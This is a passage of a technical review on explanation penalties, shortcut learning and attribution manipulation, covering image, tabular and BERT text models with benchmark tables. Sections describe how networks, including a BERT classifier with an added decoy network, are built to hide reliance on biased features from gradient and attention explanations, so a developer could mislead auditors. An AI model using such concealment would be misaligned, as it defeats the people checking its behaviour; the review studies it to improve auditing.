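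Anders and colleagues propose projecting each gradient onto the surface and discarding the rest, as shown in the last row of the table. In theory, this makes the explanations of $g$ and $\tilde g$ identical. In their image experiments, the projected maps were similar for the original and manipulated networks. Even when networks were trained specifically to manipulate the projected maps, these maps remained considerably more robust than unprojected maps. The method requires an estimate of the surface around each input, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR10.

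However, projection does not solve the problem of copies. The gradients of $f = s$ and $f = t$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both project to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the projected score now detects the model that uses $t$. But suppose a core feature $c$ also equals $s$ and $t$ throughout the data. The model $f = c$ then projects to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, just as the two shortcut models do, and a penalty on the projected slope for $s$ would penalize a model that uses only the core feature. No score that depends only on the model's behaviour on such data can distinguish these models. Distinguishing them requires examples in which the features differ, or further information about which features should matter.

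### Penalising a protected attribute

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to an ordinary explanation penalty, in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They tried to conceal a model's dependence on a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. They trained existing networks further with an extra loss term, the average absolute derivative of the classification loss with respect to that attribute. This is a gradient penalty on one marked feature, with the log-probability of the true class as the differentiated output, except that it uses absolute values instead of squares. A protected attribute isn't necessarily a shortcut, since it may still predict the label in deployment, but here too the question is whether the model's dependence on the feature falls along with the feature's attribution score.

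The experiment covered ten combinations of dataset and attribute from four tabular datasets, and each person's features were ranked by attribution. The table gives the average rank of sex in the Adult dataset, where networks predict whether a person has a high income. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

| Attribution method | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
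| Input gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 |

Training used only the gradient, but sex fell close to last place under every attribution method, including on test data. The penalty cannot have simply shrunk all the slopes in equal proportion, because that would have left the ranking unchanged.

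Some of the models' predictions differed. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, test accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points and 10.3% of test predictions changed. Across all ten combinations, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points and 7.4% to 19.0% of predictions changed. The 19.0% was for age in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. A change in nearly one in five predictions is substantial, although Dimanov and colleagues describe the number of mismatches as small.

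Dimanov and colleagues consider two explanations. The penalty might have flattened the slopes and left the model otherwise much the same, or the model might have stopped using the attribute. The first, which they describe in an earlier workshop version, is the failure that $G(s)$ illustrates. They favour it because their penalised networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained with the attribute held constant. They also plotted the average output for each value of the attribute and concluded that a model "can change significantly with respect to the target attribute", which fits either explanation.

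Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, applied the same kind of penalty to sex in the Adult data and reached the opposite conclusion. Instead of slopes, they calculated Shapley values, which measure how the output changes when features are replaced with other people's values. The value for sex dropped to zero, and they concluded that the output no longer depended on sex. Yet the new model made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of people in the test set, and the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The Shapley values for marital status and relationship (a category that includes "husband" and "wife") had risen because the model had switched to using these features as imperfect proxies for sex.

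For the Adult data, the second account seems better supported. An average Shapley value of zero could hide effects that cancel, but Dimanov and colleagues also found that sex ranked low with SHAP and LIME, which respond to finite changes in a feature. Those methods should have ranked sex highly if the network still reversed its decisions when sex was flipped. The comparison with the constant-attribute networks is also less direct, because the penalised networks started from a fully trained model that used the attribute, which may account for some of their accuracy. However, flattening could have played a larger part in the nine other combinations they studied.

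Under either account, the score for the protected attribute does not reliably show how the model treats people. Dimanov and colleagues measured unfairness in six ways and found no consistent effect of the penalty, which made some models fairer and others less fair. An ablation test on sex alone would show no effect in Begley and colleagues' model, although its predictions differed between men and women almost as much as before.

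Begley and colleagues suggest using Shapley values that add up to the difference between the two groups' average predictions. A model can still shift the scores from sex to marital status, but it can't reduce their sum without narrowing that difference. A similar sum for a shortcut would require otherwise comparable examples with and without the shortcut, which the skin-lesion archive lacks for malignant lesions.

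### Misleading gradients in language models

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) produced a mismatch without changing the original model, a trained BERT classifier. They added the outputs of a small second network to the classifier's outputs. The second network gives almost equal scores to all classes, so it has little influence on predictions, but it has very steep slopes at words that don't matter. The steep term $0.01\tanh(1000c)$ works on the same principle.

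The combined model made the same prediction as the original for 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the sentence pairs in an inference task. The table shows how often the first word of the text had the highest attribution when Wang and colleagues chose that word as the decoy.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, combined | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, combined |
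|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Integrated gradients were hardly affected, probably because they depend on how much the output changes along a whole path, and the second network's output barely changes. However, when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word had the highest integrated gradient in 47.8% of sentiment examples but only 5.6% of the sentence pairs. Integrated gradients were also misleading for the image networks of Anders and colleagues. A path from a black image to a photograph runs mostly through inputs far from the data, where training does not determine the network's slopes.

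Wang and colleagues trained a biased classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians'. They made gender a strong cue by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. In the original model, gender pronouns received 15.2% more gradient attribution than the average word. In the combined model, which used common function words as the decoy, gender pronouns received 55.9% less than the average word. Accuracy was 95.9% for the original model and 95.5% for the combined model. The combined model still contained the biased classifier, so there is little reason to think that its reliance on gender had decreased.

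These attributions are shares that add up to 1 across the text. The pronouns' share fell because the decoy words' gradients grew, not because the pronouns' gradients shrank. A penalty on the pronouns' raw gradients would therefore have stayed about as high as before, while a penalty on their share would have dropped.

The manipulation also disrupted tests that use gradients to decide which words to change. One such test replaces words one at a time, starting with the word that has the largest gradient, until the prediction changes. One replacement was enough for 31.7% of sentiment examples with the original model, but a similar proportion needed two with the combined model because the first word replaced was usually the decoy. An ablation test can therefore give misleading results if it uses a faulty attribution to choose which features to ablate. According to Wang and colleagues, the manipulation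 doesn't affect LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients in their standard forms, though other researchers have found ways to manipulate those methods' explanations too.

Attention weights can also be manipulated. Wang and colleagues cite *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, in which Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) manipulated the attention itself during training instead of adding a second network. Attention is a weaker target than the gradient in one respect, because it describes a single type of layer, while the gradient depends on all of a model's parameters.

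### From deliberate manipulation to ordinary training

Most of these models were deliberately built to mislead. They prove that a network can combine good predictions with a misleading attribution, but they don't show how often a researcher who applies an explanation penalty in good faith ends up with such a network. That depends on which functions training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

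In several experiments, the training favoured the misleading solution, which an ordinary penalty does not do. Anders and colleagues rewarded their networks for reproducing the original model's outputs, and Wang and colleagues kept the original model intact. The loss of Ross and colleagues rewards only correct labels, so a network that abandons the shortcut and learns the core feature is not penalised for departing from an earlier model. Their penalised network did this with the decoy digits. Misleading solutions can also be hard to reach. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues tried to train the misleading gradients directly into a text model, but its accuracy dropped noticeably, so they used a separate network.

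The theorem is also limited as evidence about shortcuts because it guarantees that $g$ and $\tilde g$ agree only on the data surface, and the dangerous inputs, such as a malignant lesion with a patch, may lie off that surface. The outputs of $\tilde g$ there depend on the slopes that the penalty has altered. A model built this way might or might not still follow the patch, and its accuracy on ordinary test data wouldn't show which.

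The experiment by Dimanov and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because gradient descent responds to the loss and not to the purpose behind it, and their loss is nearly the one that a well-meaning researcher would use. Two choices may have made the result more likely. The team started from networks that had already learned to use the attribute, and trained them for only 100 more steps, which probably favours small adjustments over a new way of making predictions. Penalising the feature from the start gives the network more opportunity to learn something else. However, adding a penalty to a trained model is a natural response to discovering a shortcut late.

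A model can shift its reliance to a copy of the penalised shortcut without deliberate manipulation. In the linear models of Khani and Liang, the weight moves to the remaining shortcut because this gives the smallest weights that fit the data, and the model of Begley and colleagues made a similar shift to marital status. A researcher who penalises one of several correlated shortcuts should therefore expect some of the reliance to move to the others. The specially shaped slopes of Anders and colleagues are much less likely to arise by accident, because an ordinary penalty does not require a particular pattern across the whole image.

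### Changing the input instead of the model

An attribution can also change while the model stays fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues altered a picture of a dog almost invisibly so that its attribution matched that of a picture of a cat. Using a trained VGG-16 network, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. They got comparable results with three other architectures.

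When only the input is changed, the model's reliance on any feature can't have changed, because the model is the same. Retraining the model may change its reliance as well as the attribution map, and only a separate test can show whether it has. Explanation penalties also change the model, so experiments with altered models are the closer comparison. These experiments are also more relevant to audits because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a developer who wants to mislead a regulator may control the model but usually can't tamper with the inputs that the regulator chooses.

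The mathematics of the two cases differs as well. Anders and colleagues use the freedom to choose slopes that lead away from the data, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues use the curvature of a function that is already fixed. The limit that Dombrowski and colleagues proved for how far the gradient can turn between nearby inputs depends on the strongest curvature $\kappa_{\max}$ of the surface of constant output. In a network with smoothed ReLU units, this curvature is itself limited:

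$$|\kappa_{\max}| \;\le\; \beta\, C$$

Here $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the smoothed unit, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, bends at zero. The unit's second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, which is 25 for $\beta = 100$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 1$. An ordinary ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$ and has a kink at zero. The limit also grows with the distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so two images that look alike may be far apart along the surface.

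Guided by this bound, Dombrowski and colleagues protected the maps from manipulation by computing them from a copy of the network with the same weights but smoothed units ($\beta$ of around 1). This recovered the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the smoothed copy needs one. The original network still makes its decisions with the sharp units. If a researcher used smoothed maps in an explanation penalty, training would constrain the slopes of the smoothed copy, whose outputs can differ from those of the original network. The researcher would still have to run ablation tests on the original.

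## How much of a known shortcut survives a gradient penalty

Researchers have tested the gradient penalty on several benchmarks with a known shortcut. They mark the shortcut, train one network with the penalty and one without, and test both on data where the shortcut no longer helps. The penalty usually raises worst-group accuracy, but the gain ranges from about 4 percentage points to more than 60, and some of the remaining error may be unrelated to the shortcut.

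### What each benchmark marks

| Benchmark | Marked feature | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits, corner square | A small square whose shade gives the label | Draws the shade at random |
| Decoy digits, half image | The half of the image whose colour gives the label | Uses the colour of a different digit |
| Decoy DERM | A coloured corner patch on a skin-lesion image | Draws the colour at random |
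| Decoy IMDB | A name that gives the label, and other suspect words | Inserts one of two names at random |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | The calibration patch | Compares groups of unaltered images |
| Plant leaves | Everything behind the leaf | Fills the background with one average colour |
| Salient ImageNet | Regions that people judged irrelevant to the class | Adds noise to those regions |

The corner-square digits follow the original design of Ross and colleagues. Heo and colleagues built the half-image version as a harder alternative, and Ghitu and colleagues built Decoy DERM and Decoy IMDB. Decoy IMDB consists of film reviews that begin with "spielberg" or "jonah". The test inserts either name at a random position, so it changes both the name and its position.

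The plant photographs were taken in a laboratory and show leaves that are healthy or infected with a fungal leaf spot. Ordinary networks exploit features of the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test images with the average pixel value of the training set. This removes the cue but doesn't test the networks on backgrounds associated with the wrong class.

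Salient ImageNet adds masks for relevant and irrelevant regions to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Both teams used six of its classes, such as gorilla and dragonfly, and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. They report *relative core sensitivity* instead of worst-group accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = 100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

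Here $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise in the irrelevant region and $a_S$ is the accuracy with noise in the core region. If these are 90% and 70%, the score is 50. The score is 0 if noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions, and its maximum is 100.

### Accuracy with and without the penalty

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy over the groups in brackets. The 2025 figures come from Ghitu and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from Heo and colleagues. The last column is the standard deviation of the penalised network's worst-group accuracy across training runs.

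| Benchmark | Year | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits, corner square | 2025 | 22.4 (63.9) | 85.4 (92.2) | 5.9 |
| Decoy digits, half image | 2023 | 10.5 (15.1) | 46.2 (72.5) | 1.1 |
| Decoy DERM | 2025 | 48.4 (50.3) | 68.3 (68.4) | 8.8 |
| Decoy IMDB | 2025 | 0.1 (50.0) | 64.7 (71.4) | 19.7 |
| Skin lesions | 2025 | 51.7 (82.0) | 63.0 (72.5) | 4.1 |
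| Skin lesions | 2023 | 55.9 (77.3) | 60.2 (76.4) | 7.4 |
| Plant leaves | 2025 | 52.5 (70.8) | 64.8 (74.5) | 20.6 |
| Plant leaves | 2023 | 54.8 (71.3) | 68.2 (72.4) | 1.4 |

The penalty clearly helps on the artificial benchmarks. On the skin lesions, the earlier study's gain is smaller than the standard deviation, and the later study's gain comes with a loss of nearly 10 points in average accuracy. Both teams also tuned weight decay, which may account for some of the improvement.

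On Decoy DERM, the penalised network's mean worst-group accuracy is within 0.1 points of its average accuracy, but it varied much more between runs (8.8 points against 1.7). The worst group can't exceed the average in any single run, so if the gap really averaged 0.1 points, the two would have varied by similar amounts. Ghitu and colleagues most likely averaged each group's accuracy over the runs before picking the lowest. If so, the worst group's accuracy in a typical run was several points below 68.3%.

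The 0.1% on Decoy IMDB could mean two things, because Ghitu and colleagues do not define the groups when they describe the dataset. If the groups combine the label with the inserted name, the ordinary network followed the name almost perfectly, scoring near 100% where the name agreed with the label and near 0% where it did not. If the groups are just the positive and negative reviews, the network gave nearly every review the same label. In either case it learned nothing useful from the rest of the review, while the penalised network learned something, though how much varied greatly from run to run.

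That result may also understate what a gradient penalty can do for text. For the reviews, Ghitu and colleagues took the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the embeddings of the suspect words. With cross-entropy loss, this is the gradient of the true class's log-probability, which shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident in that class.

The penalty achieved little on Salient ImageNet. Relative core sensitivity rose from 47.9 to 52.5 in the earlier study and from 48.5 to 51.6 in the later one, while plain accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% and from 99.1% to 95.5%. Heo and colleagues also measured accuracy with stronger noise in the irrelevant regions. The ordinary network lost 8.9 points and the penalised network lost 6.1, but the ordinary network was still more accurate, at 87.5% against 82.2%.

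The test on plant leaves is more revealing because Heo and colleagues also added increasingly strong noise to the background and left the leaf intact.

| Noise added to the background | Ordinary training, worst group (average) | Gradient penalty, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 43.5% (59.8%) | 66.1% (71.6%) |
| Medium | 38.1% (57.4%) | 53.4% (68.7%) |
| Strong | 22.0% (55.8%) | 34.8% (56.1%) |

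The penalised network's average accuracy fell by 15.5 points between weak and strong noise, to about the level of the ordinary network and not far above chance. The leaf stayed the same throughout, so poor recognition of leaf disease can't explain the fall. The network must still respond to the background, which was the marked feature, even though saliency maps for three training images showed all of its important pixels on the leaf. But strong noise looks nothing like a nutrient solution, so the test doesn't show that the network still uses the original cue.

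### Why the two decoy-digit results differ

Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% on one set of decoy digits and 46.2% on the other. The shortcuts in the two sets are so different that the gap is weak evidence about the reliability of either experiment.

Size is one difference. The corner square covers 16 of 784 pixels, about 2% of the image, whereas the other decoy covers half of it, and every pixel in that half reveals the label. A gradient penalty adds up squared slopes, which makes it lenient towards a response that the network spreads thinly. Suppose that the marked region has $D$ pixels and that the output has the same slope $g$ for each of them. The penalty is then $P = Dg^2$. Shifting every marked pixel by $\delta$ changes the output, if it responds linearly, by

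$$D g \delta = \delta\sqrt{D P}$$

For a fixed penalty, the effect a shortcut can have grows with the square root of the number of pixels it covers. A shortcut covering half of a 784-pixel image (392 pixels) can therefore have about five times the effect of one covering 16 pixels, since $\sqrt{392/16} \approx 5$.

Position matters at least as much. Rieger and colleagues point out that the corner squares always appear in the same few places and don't overlap with anything else the network needs. The digits rarely reach the corners, so a network can set its weights on those pixels to zero and lose nothing. Heo and colleagues swap the decoy and digit halves at random, so every pixel belongs to the decoy in some images and to the digit in others. The network then has to identify the decoy half in each image before it can ignore it.

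The half-image test is also harsher because the colour always belongs to another digit, so a network that relied only on colour would get every image wrong. In the test with the square, the shade is chosen at random from ten, so it still matches the correct digit a tenth of the time.

The accuracy of ordinary networks varied with the decoy. With a corner square, it averaged 63.9% in Ghitu and colleagues' experiment, 60.1% in Rieger and colleagues' and 55% in the original one by Ross and colleagues, so these networks evidently learned a good deal about digits despite the square. With the half-image decoy, it was 15.1%. The size of the decoy isn't the only factor, though. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which puts a square in all four corners, an ordinary network still reached 72.5%, compared with 98.7% for one trained without squares.

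In both the 2023 and the 2025 study, another training method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 95% on the same digits, so the images contained enough information. If those results are the ceiling, the gradient penalty closed about 87% of the gap for the corner squares and 42% for the half-image decoy. A stronger penalty didn't close the rest. At strengths of 20, 100, 500 and 1,000, Heo and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracies of 33.2%, 35.2%, 36.2% and 30.5%. Their best result, 46.2%, came from a search that also varied weight decay.

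### Contextual decomposition in two settings

Rieger and colleagues proposed a different attribution for the penalty, partly to avoid the extra computation of differentiating twice. *Contextual decomposition* splits a network's output into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. It starts at the input, where the split is obvious, and carries both parts through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights $W$ can process the parts separately, since $W(\beta + \gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. A ReLU unit requires a convention for dividing its output. If $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$, the unit outputs 1, which could be divided between the two parts in more than one way.

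The penalty, CDEP, converts the $\beta$ scores of the marked region to probabilities with a softmax and adds their absolute distance from a user-supplied target to the loss. Unlike a gradient, the score measures how much a whole group of pixels contributes at their actual values, including interactions among them. Because the score is computed in a forward pass, training needs only one ordinary backward pass, and researchers can freeze the early layers and adjust the last ones quickly.

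Rieger and colleagues found that both penalties raised test accuracy on the corner-square digits by similar amounts, from 60.1% to 97.2% with CDEP and to 99.0% with the gradient penalty. On the skin lesions, CDEP did better than the gradient penalty. The table gives AUROC, the ranking measure from the watermark experiment, for distinguishing malignant from benign images.

| Training | AUROC, test images without patches | AUROC, all test images |
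|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, no patches in the training images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Heo and colleagues could not repeat this success. With CDEP, their worst-group accuracy was 10.0% on the half-image digits, slightly lower than with ordinary training, and 54.2% on the plant leaves, with a standard deviation of 24.7 points. On the skin lesions it was 60.9%, about the same as with the gradient penalty.

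They suggest that the difference comes from the networks and the metrics. Rieger and colleagues started with a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layers. It probably represents coloured patches and skin texture separately before the penalty is applied, so training only has to adjust how much the network relies on each. Heo and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch, which had to learn its visual features while satisfying the penalty. The larger decoy explains why all the methods did worse on the digits.

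Tuning may have favored a different method in each comparison. Heo and colleagues searched over weight decay for the gradient penalty but not for CDEP. In Rieger and colleagues' comparison, the gradient penalty was at a disadvantage because of its memory demands. According to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer, which makes it hard to apply to attention-based networks. This weakness is less likely to be the cause, because Heo and colleagues' networks consisted of standard convolutional, linear and ReLU layers. Neither team varied pretraining, decoy size and tuning one at a time, so the experiments don't show which mattered most.

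Rieger and colleagues also tested a shortcut that no mask can isolate. They gave each digit class its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test, so the same pixels carried both colour and shape. They then penalised the contributions of single pixels, reasoning that one pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape. CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while accuracy with the gradient penalty stayed at 0.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. CDEP evidently reduced the reliance on colour, but the network still misclassified 69% of the images.

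### Errors that moved from one group to another

The skin-lesion results of Heo and colleagues look different once the groups are separated.

| Group | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| Benign, with patch | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Malignant | 79.6% | 63.2% |

Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose by 11.2 points, which is what the penalty was meant to achieve. But accuracy on malignant lesions fell by 16.4 points, so the share of cancers that the network missed went from about one in five to more than one in three. Worst-group accuracy still went up. (The reported 60.2% is lower than every figure in the right-hand column because the worst group differed between runs.)

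Both benign groups improved and the malignant group got worse, which would also happen if the network had simply become more likely to answer "benign". If the network had stopped treating the patch as a sign of health, its accuracy on benign images with patches should have fallen or at best stayed the same. But its error rate on those images fell from 3.5% to 1.0%, proportionally a much larger improvement than on benign images without patches.

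The archive has no malignant lesions beside a patch, so the first and last rows of the table compare benign with malignant images when no patch is present. If the penalty had made the network rely more on the lesion, the network should have become better at telling these two groups apart. The average of the two accuracies went from about 68% to about 65%. This is no sign of improvement, but the drop is too small to be evidence of a real decline, given only three runs and a standard deviation of 11.3 points on the malignant group.

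A shifted threshold doesn't affect Rieger and colleagues' AUROC figures, because AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the images. On images without patches, it fell from 0.87 to 0.75 with the gradient penalty. These images had no patch to mislead the network, so the loss has to come from poorer use of the lesion, though the restricted training settings may have contributed as much as the penalty. The gradients that Ghitu and colleagues measured on these photographs also suggest poorer use of the lesion.

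The second row of the AUROC table shows that a network trained only on images without patches scored 0.93 on the full test set, the same as one trained on images with patches. This supports Heo and colleagues' suspicion that benign images with patches are easy to classify for other reasons, so high accuracy on them is poor evidence that a network relies on the patch.

### Telling a surviving shortcut from weakened core features

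When a penalised network gets 15% of the scrambled decoy digits wrong, the square may still be misleading it, or it may have become worse at reading digits. Accuracy on scrambled data alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a researcher can by testing the same network with the square aligned with the label, scrambled, and absent. The figures below are invented to show how the results would differ.

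| Penalised network | Aligned | Scrambled | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads digits well but still uses the square | 99% | 85% | 96% |
| Ignores the square but reads digits poorly | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The drop from aligned to scrambled measures reliance on the shortcut. The researcher also needs a reference network with the same architecture, trained without the shortcut, to measure damage to the core features. If that network classifies 96% of plain digits correctly, the second network in the table has lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on plain digits and the first has lost none. A network can have both problems, and the two measurements together would detect them.

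The wrong answers could also show whether the network relied on colour. In the half-image test, the colour always corresponds to a particular wrong digit. A network misled by the colour would tend to give that digit, whereas one that merely read digits poorly would give it in roughly one error out of nine. Heo and colleagues report accuracies but not how often the wrong answers matched the colour, so the cause of their 46.2% accuracy on the worst digit remains unclear.

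Most of the studies report only part of the comparison. For the decoy benchmarks, Ghitu and colleagues give accuracy on scrambled data but not the same network's accuracy with the cue aligned. For the skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues come closer by reporting results for all images and for images without patches, but scrambling the cue would require edited photographs. Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images and measured the loss of accuracy, but only for networks trained to withstand changes in the marked pixels, not for networks trained ordinarily or with the gradient penalty alone.

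Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on film reviews with planted cues, such as "he" in negative reviews and "she" in positive ones. CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased reviews that contained a pronoun from 64.2% to 78.0%. With "the" and "a" as the cue, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. Again, without a comparison network trained on reviews without planted cues, it's impossible to say how much of the remaining error comes from the planted words and how much from the difficulty of the task.

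Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, ran the more informative comparison on the corner-square digits. They tested each network with the squares' original shades and again with the shades permuted among the labels, and they trained a reference network on clean digits. All the networks performed similarly when the shades matched the labels. After the permutation, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, but the network trained with the gradient penalty was affected about as little as the reference network. On this benchmark, the penalty removed nearly all reliance on the shortcut without noticeably damaging digit recognition.

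That success depended on data that a practitioner might not have. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength by measuring the loss on validation images with permuted shades, and Heo and colleagues validated their half-image networks on mismatched colours. Both teams could directly see how much their networks relied on the shortcut while they tuned the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to X-rays with text tags in the corners, the gradient penalty left some of the deeper networks strongly dependent on the tags.

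## When attribution maps improve and behaviour does not

Accuracy on data with the shortcut scrambled shows whether an explanation penalty changed a network's behaviour, while an attribution map shows whether it changed the attributions it directly targets. Dembinsky and colleagues measured both on the same networks, for three kinds of shortcut, to check whether they improve together. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR10 photographs and trained networks to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the class of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set kept this link and another assigned the shortcut at random.

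The marked features were all the pixels outside the item. The team compared four additions to the classification loss, two acting on the attributions and two on the training images.

| Objective | What it adds | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Penalises the share of attribution outside the item | Attributions |
| Alignment | Rewards maps that resemble the item's mask | Attributions |
| Sufficiency | Trains the network to classify copies that show only the item | Images |
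| Uncertainty | Trains the network to give every class the same probability when the item is hidden | Images |

Invariance is a gradient penalty in relative form. It converts the input gradients into non-negative scores $\xi_i$ that add up to 1, and penalises the sum of the scores outside the item's mask $E$:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{i \notin E} \xi_i$$

Shrinking all of a network's gradients in equal proportion can't lower this penalty. The main measure of plausibility, the share of attribution inside the item, equals $1 - L_{\text{inv}}$ when the map is also an input gradient. Training uses the gradient for the true class and evaluation uses the gradient for the predicted class, but these differ only when the network is wrong. Training with the invariance penalty therefore optimises almost exactly the quantity used to evaluate it.

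The objectives that act on attributions raised the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The objectives that act on images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The sufficiency objective produced the clearest gains, mainly with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the item and so remains in a copy that shows only the item. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. On data without a shortcut, no objective produced a notable improvement.

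The accuracy gains are somewhat inflated, because for each objective the researchers reported whichever of five penalty strengths scored best on the test set with random shortcuts. This selection favours all the objectives, so it doesn't explain why those acting on attributions did worse. The team's other architecture, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, had less room for improvement but led to the same conclusions.

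### Reliance and faithfulness in the same networks

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested what the networks could do with each cue alone. They measured accuracy on images showing only the item, $A_{\text{item}}$, and on images showing only the shortcut, $A_{\text{shortcut}}$, and subtracted:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{item}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

With the coloured square, ordinary networks had a negative $\Phi$ even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images. Sufficiency moved $\Phi$ towards the item most reliably, while Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

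Part of Sufficiency's advantage on this test may come from its training images, which, like the test images, show the item on a plain background of the average colour. The other networks were not trained on such images, and Hooker and colleagues found that unfamiliar images alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Similarly, Uncertainty trains a network to make uncertain predictions when the item is missing, which lowers $A_{\text{shortcut}}$ without necessarily changing how much the network relies on each cue when both are present. Accuracy under random shortcuts is better evidence because those test images contain everything that ordinary images do.

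Faithfulness followed neither of these measures. To score it, the researchers removed pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest, and noted after each step whether the prediction had changed. With $n$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(b_i - t_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 if the original prediction is unchanged after the first $i$ removals of the highest-scoring pixels and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is defined the same way for the lowest-scoring pixels. Removing the pixels that a good map scores highest changes the prediction quickly. The weight $w_i$ is larger for earlier steps, and with 20 steps the first counts eight times as much as the eleventh.

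On strongly correlated backgrounds, Sufficiency improved accuracy under random shortcuts and moved $\Phi$ towards the item, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. When the square matched the class 95% of the time, combining the four objectives improved accuracy, $\Phi$ and plausibility but also lowered faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The ordinary network's map had been implausible but faithful, because it highlighted the square that the network used.

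The size of the two cues could also explain the drop. A compact square covers few pixels, so a network that depends on it can change its prediction at the first removal step, which counts most toward the score. A network that depends on a whole garment may keep its prediction until many more pixels are removed. Its map could be just as accurate and still get a lower score, so the drop by itself is weak evidence that the new maps misrepresent the network.

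The size of the improvement also depends on the attribution method. Training penalised the plain gradient, and the improvement in plausibility carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It carried over more weakly and less consistently to SHAP, LIME and maps made by covering parts of the image, all of which measure the effect of finite changes in the input. A researcher who checks a gradient penalty with another gradient-based map is therefore likely to see a larger improvement than one who checks it by covering pixels.

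### Maps that locate brain tumours better

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), localisation improved even though training never used a mask. The researchers trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They used *Grad-CAM*, which builds a coarse attribution map from a late layer of the network. If $F^k$ is the $k$-th grid of activations in that layer and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class's logit over the grid, the map is

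$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

An extra loss term encouraged consistent attribution maps. When an image is flipped or cropped, its new map should match the old map flipped or cropped in the same way, and should resemble it more than it resembles the maps of other images. The term does not penalize reliance on marked features, as an explanation penalty would, and a network could satisfy it by highlighting the same shortcut every time. The result is more relevant to interpreting improved maps than to judging how well explanation penalties work.

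| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Brightest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Share of attribution in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion score | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion score | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region-removal score | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

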